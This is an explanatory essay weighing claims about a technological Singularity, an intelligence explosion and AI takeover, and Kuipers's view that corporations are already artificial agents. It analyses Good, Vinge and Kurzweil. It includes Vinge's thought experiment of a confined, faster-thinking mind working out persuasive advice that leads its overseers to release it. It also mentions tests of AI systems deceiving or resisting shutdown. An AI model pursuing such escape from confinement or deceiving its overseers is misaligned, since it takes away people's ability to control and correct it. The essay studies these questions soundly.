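# The risk of a Singularity or a robot takeover, and the argument that corporations are already artificial agents

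## Three claims about machine power, and what their terms mean

The Singularity is a predicted time when intelligence greater than any human's changes the world so much that earlier ways of understanding it fail. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in a 1983 opinion article, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. People who worry about the Singularity often also worry about a robot takeover, in which AI systems gain control of society against people's will. Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher at the University of Michigan, called both risks "very small" in the abstract of *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012). He also wrote there that people already share the world with artificial creatures that act as intelligent agents, namely corporations.

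Kuipers put three claims side by side: that a Singularity is coming, that AI systems may take over, and that artificial agents already live among us as companies. Each could be true while the other two are false. AI systems could design ever better successors until they far outstrip every scientist, yet go on doing what people ask, such as working through a health ministry's list of diseases. That would be a Singularity in which people kept control. A takeover could also happen without a Singularity, if AI never rose much above the level of a competent official but governments handed their power stations and weapons to thousands of copies of one system, which one day stopped taking orders. Companies owned property, signed contracts and sued people long before anyone built a computer, so their standing as agents does not depend on what AI does next.

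Other writers have also separated growth from danger. *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), from the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, lists an "Explosion thesis" and an "Unfriendliness thesis" as separate items. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine, and thought it might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

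Although the three claims are logically independent, accepting one can give reason to believe another. A machine far cleverer than its overseers would find it easier to escape their control, so anyone who comes to expect an intelligence explosion should usually consider a takeover more likely too. The claim about corporations is less closely related to the other two. Kuipers could hold it while dismissing both dangers from AI. He also described how humans could lose control without any involvement from AI, through their "subjugation" by corporations, which he considered a serious concern but not inevitable.

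### The Singularity, the explosion and the curve that reaches infinity

The word "singularity" was used for technological change before Vinge adopted it. In *John von Neumann* (1958), a memorial article, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a founder of computing. They had discussed ever faster technological change, which seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in one sentence, which does not mention intelligent machines. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes the remark, and Vinge noticed the omission. He thought von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. He described it as a point "where our models must be discarded and a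 new reality rules".

Mathematicians use the same word more narrowly. A growth model has a finite-time singularity if its curve reaches infinity at a definite date. A quantity that doubles every year has no such singularity, because it is finite on every date even though it eventually passes any level. But if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and the quantity reaches infinity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad describes a famous 1960 population model in which continued growth of this type would have produced an infinite number of people by 2026. The United Nations projected in 2019 that world population would instead flatten out at around 11 billion by 2100.

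Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will become infinite. He takes the date at which a model reaches infinity as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before then, much as physicists do with singularities in their own equations. Ord notes that Kurzweil himself considered such growth unlikely because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. The Singularity could therefore come about through ordinary exponential growth, and a proof that growth cannot reach infinity would not refute Vinge.

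An intelligence explosion is rapidly escalating growth in AI capability, driven by AI systems that design better AI systems. The feedback loop behind it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI contributes to the research that produces its successors. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" very broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. The loop can therefore run without an intelligence explosion. He counts AI that helps write the code for new AI systems as a minor example that already exists.

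Some confusion is unavoidable because philosophers also use "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes a loose sense (ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences), a very strict sense (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and a moderate sense (the intelligence explosion), which he considers the core meaning and adopts. When Chalmers argues for a singularity and Thorstad argues against one, they disagree mainly about how fast machine intelligence can grow.

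*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) records that the mathematician Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them "to take control". Those words could mean either that people would lose control or that they would give it away. Only the first is a takeover, which means a loss of control against people's will. A society that freely hands its decisions to machines, and could take them back, has not been taken over.

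### Good's argument and its missing premise

Nearly all later talk of an explosion goes back to a passage of a few sentences in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). With its steps set out one by one, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any human in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
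3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Therefore, once such a machine exists, there will "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge includes this condition when he quotes the passage, but Chalmers ends his quotation just before it, which makes the explosion seem like all Good had in mind. Good hoped the machine would be built, and he opened his paper by stating that human survival depends on building one early.

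The first round of improvement follows easily. Chalmers reasons that a machine that designs better than people can design something more intelligent than the best machine people could make. People made this machine, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. But an explosion takes many rounds, and Good assumed without saying so that each improvement makes the next at least as easy. Chalmers calls his version of this premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

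The outcome depends on how much each generation of machines improves on the last. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, where a 10 percent gain leads to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Each machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but intelligence levels off about 21 percent above where it began. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, also identifies the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further ability a system gains when it uses its ability to improve minds.

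Chalmers supports the premise with the example of Turing. He suggests that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad considers this weak evidence because it comes from one moment, at the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. It doesn't show what would happen in the fortieth round. He also objects that the example conflates intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and could not have done his work. Thorstad argues against the premise by citing research in other fields, where good ideas grow harder to find as the easy ones run out. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs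 in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He thinks the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the researchers, so machines would face it too.

Thorstad is right that one anecdote cannot support a claim about dozens of generations, but his own evidence is also limited. Harder problems slow research down, but in an intelligence explosion the supply of research labour also grows, and economists use growth models to try to determine which effect is larger. The premise also does not have to hold for ever. Chalmers observes that a limited run of improvements would be enough if it ended in superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds. Critics and defenders therefore both need to show whether the slowdown would take hold within the first few dozen rounds of improvement.

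When Good writes "unquestionably", he overlooks a second gap, between what a machine could do and what will happen. Chalmers adds the qualification "absent defeaters". His defeaters are disasters, a lack of interest in continuing, and deliberate prevention, and he was inclined to think these more serious obstacles than diminishing returns. If a government banned the next generation of machines, for example, all of Good's premises would still hold, but there would be no explosion.

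### What makes something an agent

Kuipers's claim about corporations depends on the definition of "agent", which he took from a leading AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. An agent is anything one can view as "perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through actuators, the parts it uses to act. A person has eyes and hands, a robot has cameras and motors, and a program receives keystrokes and writes files.

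This is a weak test. A thermostat that senses a room's temperature and switches on the boiler meets it or comes very close. A company that changes its prices in response to its sales figures would pass just as easily, so on this reading Kuipers's claim would be true but not very interesting.

Kuipers's definition is more demanding. He says a corporation can have goals, make plans to reach them and use its resources to carry out those plans, and that any intelligent agent must also represent knowledge and draw inferences from it. The thermostat's set temperature might loosely be called a goal, but the thermostat cannot look for another way to warm the room when the boiler breaks. It is harder to say whether a company's goals are its own or only those of the people who run it. Neither definition involves consciousness. Kuipers thinks it unlikely that a corporation is conscious in any meaningful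 sense, and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone for the purposes of his argument.

A takeover requires agents of the stronger kind, because only a system that pursues goals can pursue them against people's wishes. It usually also involves misalignment, researchers' term for a difference between an agent's goals and the goals its makers or society want it to have.

### Probability without precedent

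"Very small" describes a probability without giving a number. An insurer can estimate the yearly chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but a Singularity has never happened, so there is nothing to count. In such cases, a probability usually expresses how strongly a person believes that the event will happen, given what they know. Philosophers call this a credence. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that his credence in human-level AI before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half", and that he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

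Credences are personal, but a rule that goes back to the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes governs how they should change with evidence. The odds after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a finding is ten times more likely if an intelligence explosion is coming than if it isn't. A person who began at one chance in a thousand should end near one in a hundred, and a person who began at one in two should end at ten in eleven. They still disagree widely, though both have handled the evidence correctly. Thorstad gives the explosion a low prior probability because it requires such unusual growth, so he demands strong evidence for it. No evidence can move a person who starts at zero. Good, who was a Bayesian, gave even the existence of God a small positive probability for this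 reason, according to Gizmodo.

One outcome seldom shows whether a probability estimate was reasonable. I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but claims made at slightly better than even odds should fail almost half the time. A long record of forecasts would be a better test, but none exists for events like these.

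People therefore support their numbers in other ways. Some extend a measured trend, such as the falling price of computing, to predict a date. Economists and mathematicians write equations for the feedback between AI and AI research and study which conditions would produce runaway growth. Philosophers break a takeover into steps, give each a probability and multiply the probabilities. Researchers test whether AI systems disobey, deceive or resist being switched off, and investigators reconstruct cases where systems did so outside tests. Surveys and forecasting tournaments collect estimates from experts and from people with good forecasting records on other questions.

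The claim about corporations concerns the present, so the evidence for it is different. Philosophers ask whether an organised group can form beliefs and goals that none of its members hold. Court cases and business history show how companies have treated the people around them, and how well the law has restrained them. Recently, some firms have put AI systems in charge of small businesses, in public view. Kuipers had little fear of AI systems, but he thought corporations were already powerful artificial agents.

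## Vinge's argument that superhuman intelligence ends the human era

*The Coming Technological Singularity* predicts that within thirty years people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". Vinge, a novelist and a mathematician at San Diego State University, presented the essay in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He based his prediction mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware and on an analogy with evolution, and he argued that competition would keep anyone from calling a halt.

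Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and cleverer than any person. Large networks might wake up together with their users. Interfaces might tie people to computers so closely that the users would count as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence that superhuman intelligence would arrive. But he also wrote that all of them except the biological one depend largely on better hardware, so a stall in hardware would delay three of the four.

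### The hardware trend and the analogy with evolution

Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement in computer hardware over the previous decades. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do so much computing that the gap could be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, the smaller gap would close in about fifteen years and the larger one in about fifty. The hardware trend could suggest only an earliest likely date, because Vinge also expected many false starts with the software and thought self-aware machines would come after hardware was well past the brain's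 power.

Vinge used evolution to explain why change would then be so fast. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation on real creatures. People can imagine an action and its results without carrying it out, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought computers that ran such simulations much faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. In a later essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which Gizmodo quotes, he imagined a successful experiment that transforms the world within hours. He based this partly on the Slammer worm, a malicious program that copied itself across the internet in 2003. The worm's speed is poor evidence of how fast a mind can improve, because Slammer was a finished program that only had to spread.

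The economist Robin Hanson organized a discussion of Vinge's claims in 1998, which he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment, and thirteen did. Vinge then replied, and an open debate by email followed. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster, and he saw two problems with this. First, progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. Second, computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress.

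Hal Finney answered in the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) that computers might still supply too little of the world's thinking power to make a difference, but might supply most of it within a few decades. Hanson replied that the economy might then double every two years, but he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge. (At 3 percent annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years.) Finney's answer is reasonable, but if he is right, the past decades of faster computers don't support Vinge's claim about speed either.

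### Competition, confinement and the faster mind

Vinge believed that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government is in deadly fear of it. Advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages that a country which forbids them merely lets someone else get them first. This explains well why one country would not stop alone, but it is a weaker argument against a treaty that binds all the rivals and lets each inspect the others, which he did not discuss. In the worst form of the race, which Vinge described in his 1998 replies, two states are each convinced that the first to build a superhuman intelligence will win outright, and they take bigger and bigger risks in the final hours. He thought that might be "a real extinction event".

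Eric Drexler, who wrote about nanotechnology, had suggested keeping superhuman machines under physical confinement or built-in rules so that people could use their results safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to their homes, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. While a master spent one minute on a reply, the prisoner would have almost two years to plan the next message. Over time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that led to release. But the prisoner would still have to learn what persuades the masters, who control what comes into the house. Vinge's example is a good reason to distrust confinement, though it doesn't prove that it must fail.

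He rejected built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, for another reason. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, and that competitors would favour the more dangerous model. This objection depends on his argument about competition.

The prisoner who only thinks faster has what Vinge calls "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would also require a better kind of mind. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would ever produce a human insight. Faster hardware alone therefore gives only the weak kind, so the hardware trend he used to predict a date cannot establish that the strong kind will follow. Max More, one of Hanson's commentators, thought human-level machines were plausible but superintelligence was much more remote. Vinge replied that most people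 he met found human-level machines harder to believe in.

### Groups of people as superhuman minds

Two of Vinge's routes, computer networks and human-computer interfaces, make people part of the superhuman mind. He called this approach intelligence amplification and thought it was probably much easier than AI alone, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in human beings. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. One project he recommended was software that would make a team on a local network more effective than its individual members. It would keep the group focused on the task and separate people's expertise from their egos. He proposed regarding the group's activity as a "combination organism". He thought the internet, as a combined tool of people and machines, might bring on the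 Singularity before anything else did.

A team with shared databases and rules for working together is close to what a company already is, so Vinge is closer to Kuipers than his reputation as a prophet of AI suggests. *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, a 1996 essay that Vinge attached to his replies, treats the business corporation as a model for minds after the Singularity. Companies change size constantly, and when one loses to a competitor, its knowledge can often survive elsewhere. Superhuman minds might likewise combine to work on a hard problem and then split into smaller selves. But Vinge did not claim that companies were already such minds. For now, he called the idea that corporations are living creatures "a whimsy or a legal contrivance", or else an excuse for tyranny.

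Damien Sullivan went further in the discussion by Finney and colleagues. Firms make things that no single person fully understands, such as a Boeing 747, and a chief executive's decisions rest on more prior processing than any individual could do. He concluded that the Singularity had already happened as far as superhuman accomplishments go. Vinge recalled a similar remark from a 1982 AI conference, where an audience member thought the gentlest version of the Singularity, in which humanity and its technology form one great creature, had happened centuries ago.

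If Sullivan is right, superhuman intelligence can exist without ending the human era. But Vinge predicted minds that would no longer have to wait for people. The firms Sullivan describes depend on people at every stage, and a meeting of a thousand engineers takes at least as long as a meeting of ten.

### Whether anyone can see past the Singularity

Vinge wrote in 1993 that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", but he still described some possible outcomes. Humanity might become extinct, or minds of roughly human ability might survive as components of larger ones, some of them only processing signals. In the best case, people would become their own successors and live indefinitely. Even then, he doubted that a mind that had grown for thousands of years would have much fellow-feeling with the person it had once been.

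Several of Hanson's commentators objected to the claim that people cannot know what the world would be like after the Singularity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if this were true, people would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since they could not anticipate the effects of their actions. He thought people could make some predictions from the goals they gave the first superintelligence. Finney took up the comparison between people and insects, pointing out that a butterfly understands nothing of human society yet avoids large animals, and that lice have done well out of living with us. People might similarly predict a few useful things about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts.

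Vinge now claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before, and said he had never meant that anything would become infinite. His intuition was still that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he now found Hanson's view that people could understand them in a general way more plausible. The self-aware part of such a creature might be no deeper than a human mind, with vast processing underneath, so that it resembled a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson was mostly satisfied with this, but he gave up on the debate about timing and complained that Vinge's concept seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

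The milder claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open whether the human era must end. In the same discussion, the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that people and bacteria share the earth without either displacing the other, and that superhuman machines might have different goals from ours. Vinge found coexistence plausible, though he worried about "second and third rate superhumans" who might remain in human territory.

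### The forecast in October 2026

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to be created within thirty years, by March 2023. That forecast failed, because nobody had created a superhuman intelligence in his sense by then. GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that month, could write essays and computer programs but still made elementary mistakes. Vinge also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and Vinge (2010) stood by those dates. A little over four years of that period remain.

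AI systems have improved greatly since GPT-4. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students, enough for a gold medal. But experts can check the answers to contest problems, and much scientific and political work doesn't have answers of that kind. Vinge's later talks describe creatures that surpass people in every intellectual and creative dimension, a much higher standard, and no published test shows that an AI system has met it.

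The forecast also covered the other three routes. The internet now connects billions of people, but it has not become a single mind. Vinge predicted that even a slow link between brain and computer would greatly help stroke patients. Brain implants have since let some paralysed people control a computer by thought, but they restore lost abilities and do not make anyone superhuman. Biologists have not raised human intelligence beyond its natural range either.

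Vinge thought the human era might be over within a month or two of the arrival of superhuman intelligence, or even within days. The dates he predicted for that arrival look much more reasonable now than they did in 2010, but people still run the laboratories and governments, so he has not yet been proved right.

### The signs of a future without a Singularity

In 1993 Vinge also described what people should expect to see if he was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would "wake up". In 1998 he proposed a half-serious law under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each thousandfold increase in computer power would then add only the same fixed amount to what software can do.

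Vinge (2007) described the sequence of failures more specifically in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. Ambitious software projects fail, so customers stop wanting better hardware that no one can use. Manufacturers then slow down, and Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, fails even without an obvious physical barrier. He called the result the "Age of Failed Dreams".

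Part of this happened in the mid-2000s, when the clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped rising quickly, but mainly because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers turned to many processors working in parallel. Demand has not collapsed, and the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has grown steeply since 2022. Sales figures do not measure how fast chips improve, but they rule out the loss of interest that Vinge described.

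Vinge's prediction about a sign that the Singularity was coming has held up better. In 1998 he wrote that a move from conventional software engineering to unpredictable, biological methods would be a powerful clue. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, loosely modelled on the brain, which developers train on data instead of programming rule by rule. Another of his signs, lasting technological unemployment, is harder to check, because it may take years to tell whether lost jobs have merely moved to other industries. Both signs would also fit AI becoming very useful and then levelling off, so they should raise confidence in a Singularity only moderately.

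Vinge did not expect a future without a Singularity to be safe either. He still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but in the 2007 talk he sketched three alternatives. Nuclear powers might return to threatening each other with total destruction, which could end civilization in an afternoon. In a golden age, population would fall peacefully and everyone would live well. He found it more plausible that civilization would go through repeated disasters and recoveries, and admitted that almost nothing is known about how deep or long such cycles would be. He mainly proposed building self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would first require launch costs to fall to a tenth of their level or less. People on many worlds could then learn from each other's mistakes instead of having only one planet's history to learn from.

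## Kurzweil's extrapolation of technological trends

Ray Kurzweil relies on measured trends far more than Vinge did. He built early machines that read print aloud and recognized speech, and he began studying technological trends to time his products well. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he claimed that technology improves exponentially and that the rate of improvement is itself rising. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He expects people to merge with their machines, so he doesn't think of the Singularity as the end of the human era.

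### How short-lived technologies make a long trend

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is based on feedback. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces tools that speed up the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. A more cost-effective process also attracts more money, which speeds it up further. Kurzweil thinks this holds for both biological evolution and technology, and he treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution.

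The progress of a single technology follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then rapid, then flat as engineers exhaust the method. Kurzweil argues that a new technology then takes over and starts its own curve, and that the successive curves together form a longer exponential. He counted five such technologies in computing: the electromechanical machines of the 1890 American census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. When he plotted the speed per $1000 of 49 machines from the twentieth century, he found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the end of the century. He predicted that Moore's Law would end by 2019, but expected the longer trend to continue with three-dimensional circuits, possibly made of carbon nanotubes.

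A series of S-curves makes an exponential only if new technologies arrive soon enough and raise the ceiling far enough. If a new technology takes over every ten years and its ceiling is always ten times higher than the last one, computing power grows tenfold per decade. If the next technology arrives ten years late, or only doubles the ceiling, growth falls below that rate. Kurzweil expects successors to arrive on time because investors start looking for one as the old technology matures. By 1960, for example, when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, transistors already had a market in portable radios. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from four changes of technology in one industry, and it doesn't predict how good the next technology will be.

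Kurzweil also extended the law from computing to progress in general, which he thought was doubling its pace every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. This figure counts each decade at the pace reached by its end, while smooth growth at the same rate would give about 15,000. A larger problem is that progress in general, unlike a machine's calculations per second, has no unit, so nobody can check whether a year contained four years of progress.

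### What the equations yield

The 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. Kurzweil first makes two assumptions:

1. V = C₁W, so computing power is proportional to knowledge.
2. dW/dt = C₂V, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power.

He writes the second equation as an integral, which is equivalent as long as the world starts with some knowledge. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself. The solution is W = W₀e^(C₁C₂t), where W₀ is the initial knowledge. This is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time.

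But the doubling times in his data were getting shorter. He therefore added that spending on computers, N, grows exponentially too, and that knowledge depends on all the computing the world pays for, N × V. Writing k for C₁C₂ and e^(ct) for the spending, we get:

dW/dt = k e^(ct) W

W = W₀ exp[(k/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]

The model now produces double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises by a fixed percentage each year. W is still finite on every date, so the model has no finite-time singularity. Kurzweil likewise wrote that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large".

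The solution printed in the essay, V = a(b^(ct))^(dt), is different and wrong. Kurzweil calls it a double exponential, but the two powers multiply, so the exponent contains t² and the growth rate rises by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. This growth is faster than exponential but slower than double exponential.

The mistake does not affect his dates, because he took them from a separate formula that he fitted to the twentieth-century machines:

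calculations per second per $1000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This one is a true double exponential. It implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and four months in 2100.

The first assumption strongly affects whether such a model reaches infinity. Kurzweil called V = C₁W conservative, because independent innovations usually multiply each other's effect. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that they do multiply, so that V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, this gives a regular Moore's Law. But if computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = e^W, and V = 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1. We cannot tell from past prices which assumption will hold, because people did most of the research during the period they cover.

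In *Appendix L*, the historian Bess objects that such exponential growth is unsustainable and that Kurzweil's reasoning, taken literally, soon becomes absurd. He describes a first doubling that takes fourteen years, a second that takes seven, "and so on". If the intervals kept halving, progress would become infinite after 28 years, in 2028. Kurzweil's rule that the pace doubles every decade does not imply this. Under that rule, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the total time grows without limit. Bess is still right that growth in a finite world must eventually stop. Kurzweil agrees, but he puts the limits of matter and energy a couple of centuries away.

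### How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power in order to relate computing power to intelligence. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. His formula gives about 2023 as the year when $1000 would buy that much computing power. An estimate ten times higher would delay the date by only about three years at his growth rates, so he was not worried about errors in the estimate.

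Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and also forecast how the software would be developed. He expected it to come mainly from copying the brain's design, using ever better scanners and eventually blood-cell-sized robots that would travel through the brain's capillaries. In the 2005 book he expected working models of the brain's regions by about the middle of the 2020s, and a machine that could pass for human in conversation by 2029. He has a $20,000 bet on that date with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

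The later date, 2045, comes from comparing the total capacity of computers with that of human brains. Kurzweil projected in the book that $1000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, roughly his estimate for all human brains together. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times $1000, each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of the whole human race. He considered that change profound enough to call 2045 the Singularity. The projected curve has no break in that year, and a threshold of a million times human capacity would give an earlier date.

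Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. In a June 2024 interview with the *Guardian*, he also gave 2045 as the date but spoke of only a millionfold expansion.

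The hardware has fallen behind his formula. He expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's computing power by 2010, and they did in about 2013. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599, performs about 83 trillion operations per second at ordinary precision. That is about 5 × 10^13 operations per second per $1000, which the formula predicted for about 2015. The card was therefore about seven years late, or about four if we count the coarser 8-bit arithmetic that many AI programs use. Computing has continued to get cheaper quickly, but the doubling time has not kept shrinking.

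Software has kept closer to Kurzweil's dates. In 2001 he predicted that computers would read and understand documents by the second decade of the century, and language models began to do this convincingly around the end of that decade. AI has improved so much since then that his 2029 forecast no longer seems eccentric. So far he has been largely wrong about the method, because he expected developers to copy the design of the brain and they instead trained language models on enormous amounts of text.

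### Modis and the chart of milestones

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil also tried to show acceleration over billions of years. He plotted how long ago milestones such as the first cells, the first tools and the computer occurred against the time from each to the next. The points lie close to a straight line when both scales are logarithmic, and the gaps between milestones shrink steadily towards the present.

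Some of the data came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who drew the opposite conclusion. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis combined thirteen lists of milestones and fitted both an exponential curve and a logistic (S-shaped) curve. He preferred the logistic curve, partly because it fitted well and partly on grounds of common sense. On that curve, change had already reached its fastest rate and would slow down. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he argued that apparent exponentials in nature turn out to be the early parts of S-curves.

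Exponential and logistic curves are hard to tell apart early on. When a logistic process has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential that matched its start is only 11 percent higher, a difference too small to see on a chart that covers many powers of ten. Kurzweil generally answers arguments like this by saying that individual technologies do flatten, but their successors continue the trend. That answer works for computing, where he can name the successors. It is less convincing for milestones in general, because he and Modis used much the same events and each fitted the curve he found more plausible.

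The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that the acceleration in charts of historical milestones might be an illusion caused by the way people remember. We recall many events from the past decade, fewer from the decade before, and only a handful from the whole Stone Age. If list-makers choose about as many events from the past ten years as from the ninety before them and the nine hundred before those, the chart will show a straight line whatever happened. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2006 that because such charts measure time backwards from the present, they would have pointed to an imminent Singularity in any year they were drawn.

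Kurzweil defends his choice of events by saying that he used fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and that they all show the same trend. This answers the accusation that he picked events to suit himself, but not Schmidhuber's objection about memory, because all the lists were made by modern people with the same kind of memory. The chart of computer prices is much better evidence, since the speed of a machine built in 1950 does not depend on how well anyone remembers it.

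### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They accepted that hardware would improve but thought human-level AI required a deep scientific understanding of the mind, which they argued does not grow exponentially because of a "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to explain it. They also pointed out that a trend is not a physical law, so past acceleration does not guarantee future acceleration. They thought a Singularity by 2045 would require breakthroughs that nobody could foresee.

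Kurzweil replied within days in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He compared his law to the laws of thermodynamics, which describe a gas reliably although nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. On software, he cited a report to the American president which found that computers had become about 43 million times faster at solving one kind of planning problem over fifteen years. Better processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also thought Allen had exaggerated the brain's complexity, since its design has to fit into the genome. In an older essay that Kurzweil (2020) reissued for the anniversary of his book, he estimated that the human genome compresses to about 23 million bytes, less than a word-processing program.

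The comparison with a gas is weak. Physicists can explain why the average behaviour of molecules is regular, and they have tested the explanation many times, whereas technology has only one history. The genome argument does set a limit on how much information the brain's basic design contains. But a short description can be very hard to work out, and the genome produces a brain only with the help of a growing body and years of experience.

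Events since 2011 have weakened Allen and Greaves's case more than Kurzweil's. They assumed engineers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, but the makers of language models largely did not need to. The complexity brake may still slow AI research.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If Kurzweil is right, the effects should eventually appear in the economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017) worked out what the signs would be. He defined an economic singularity as growth of more than 20 percent a year and stressed that cheap computing does not produce it automatically, because "the economy does not run on bits alone". Producers also need labour, energy and materials.

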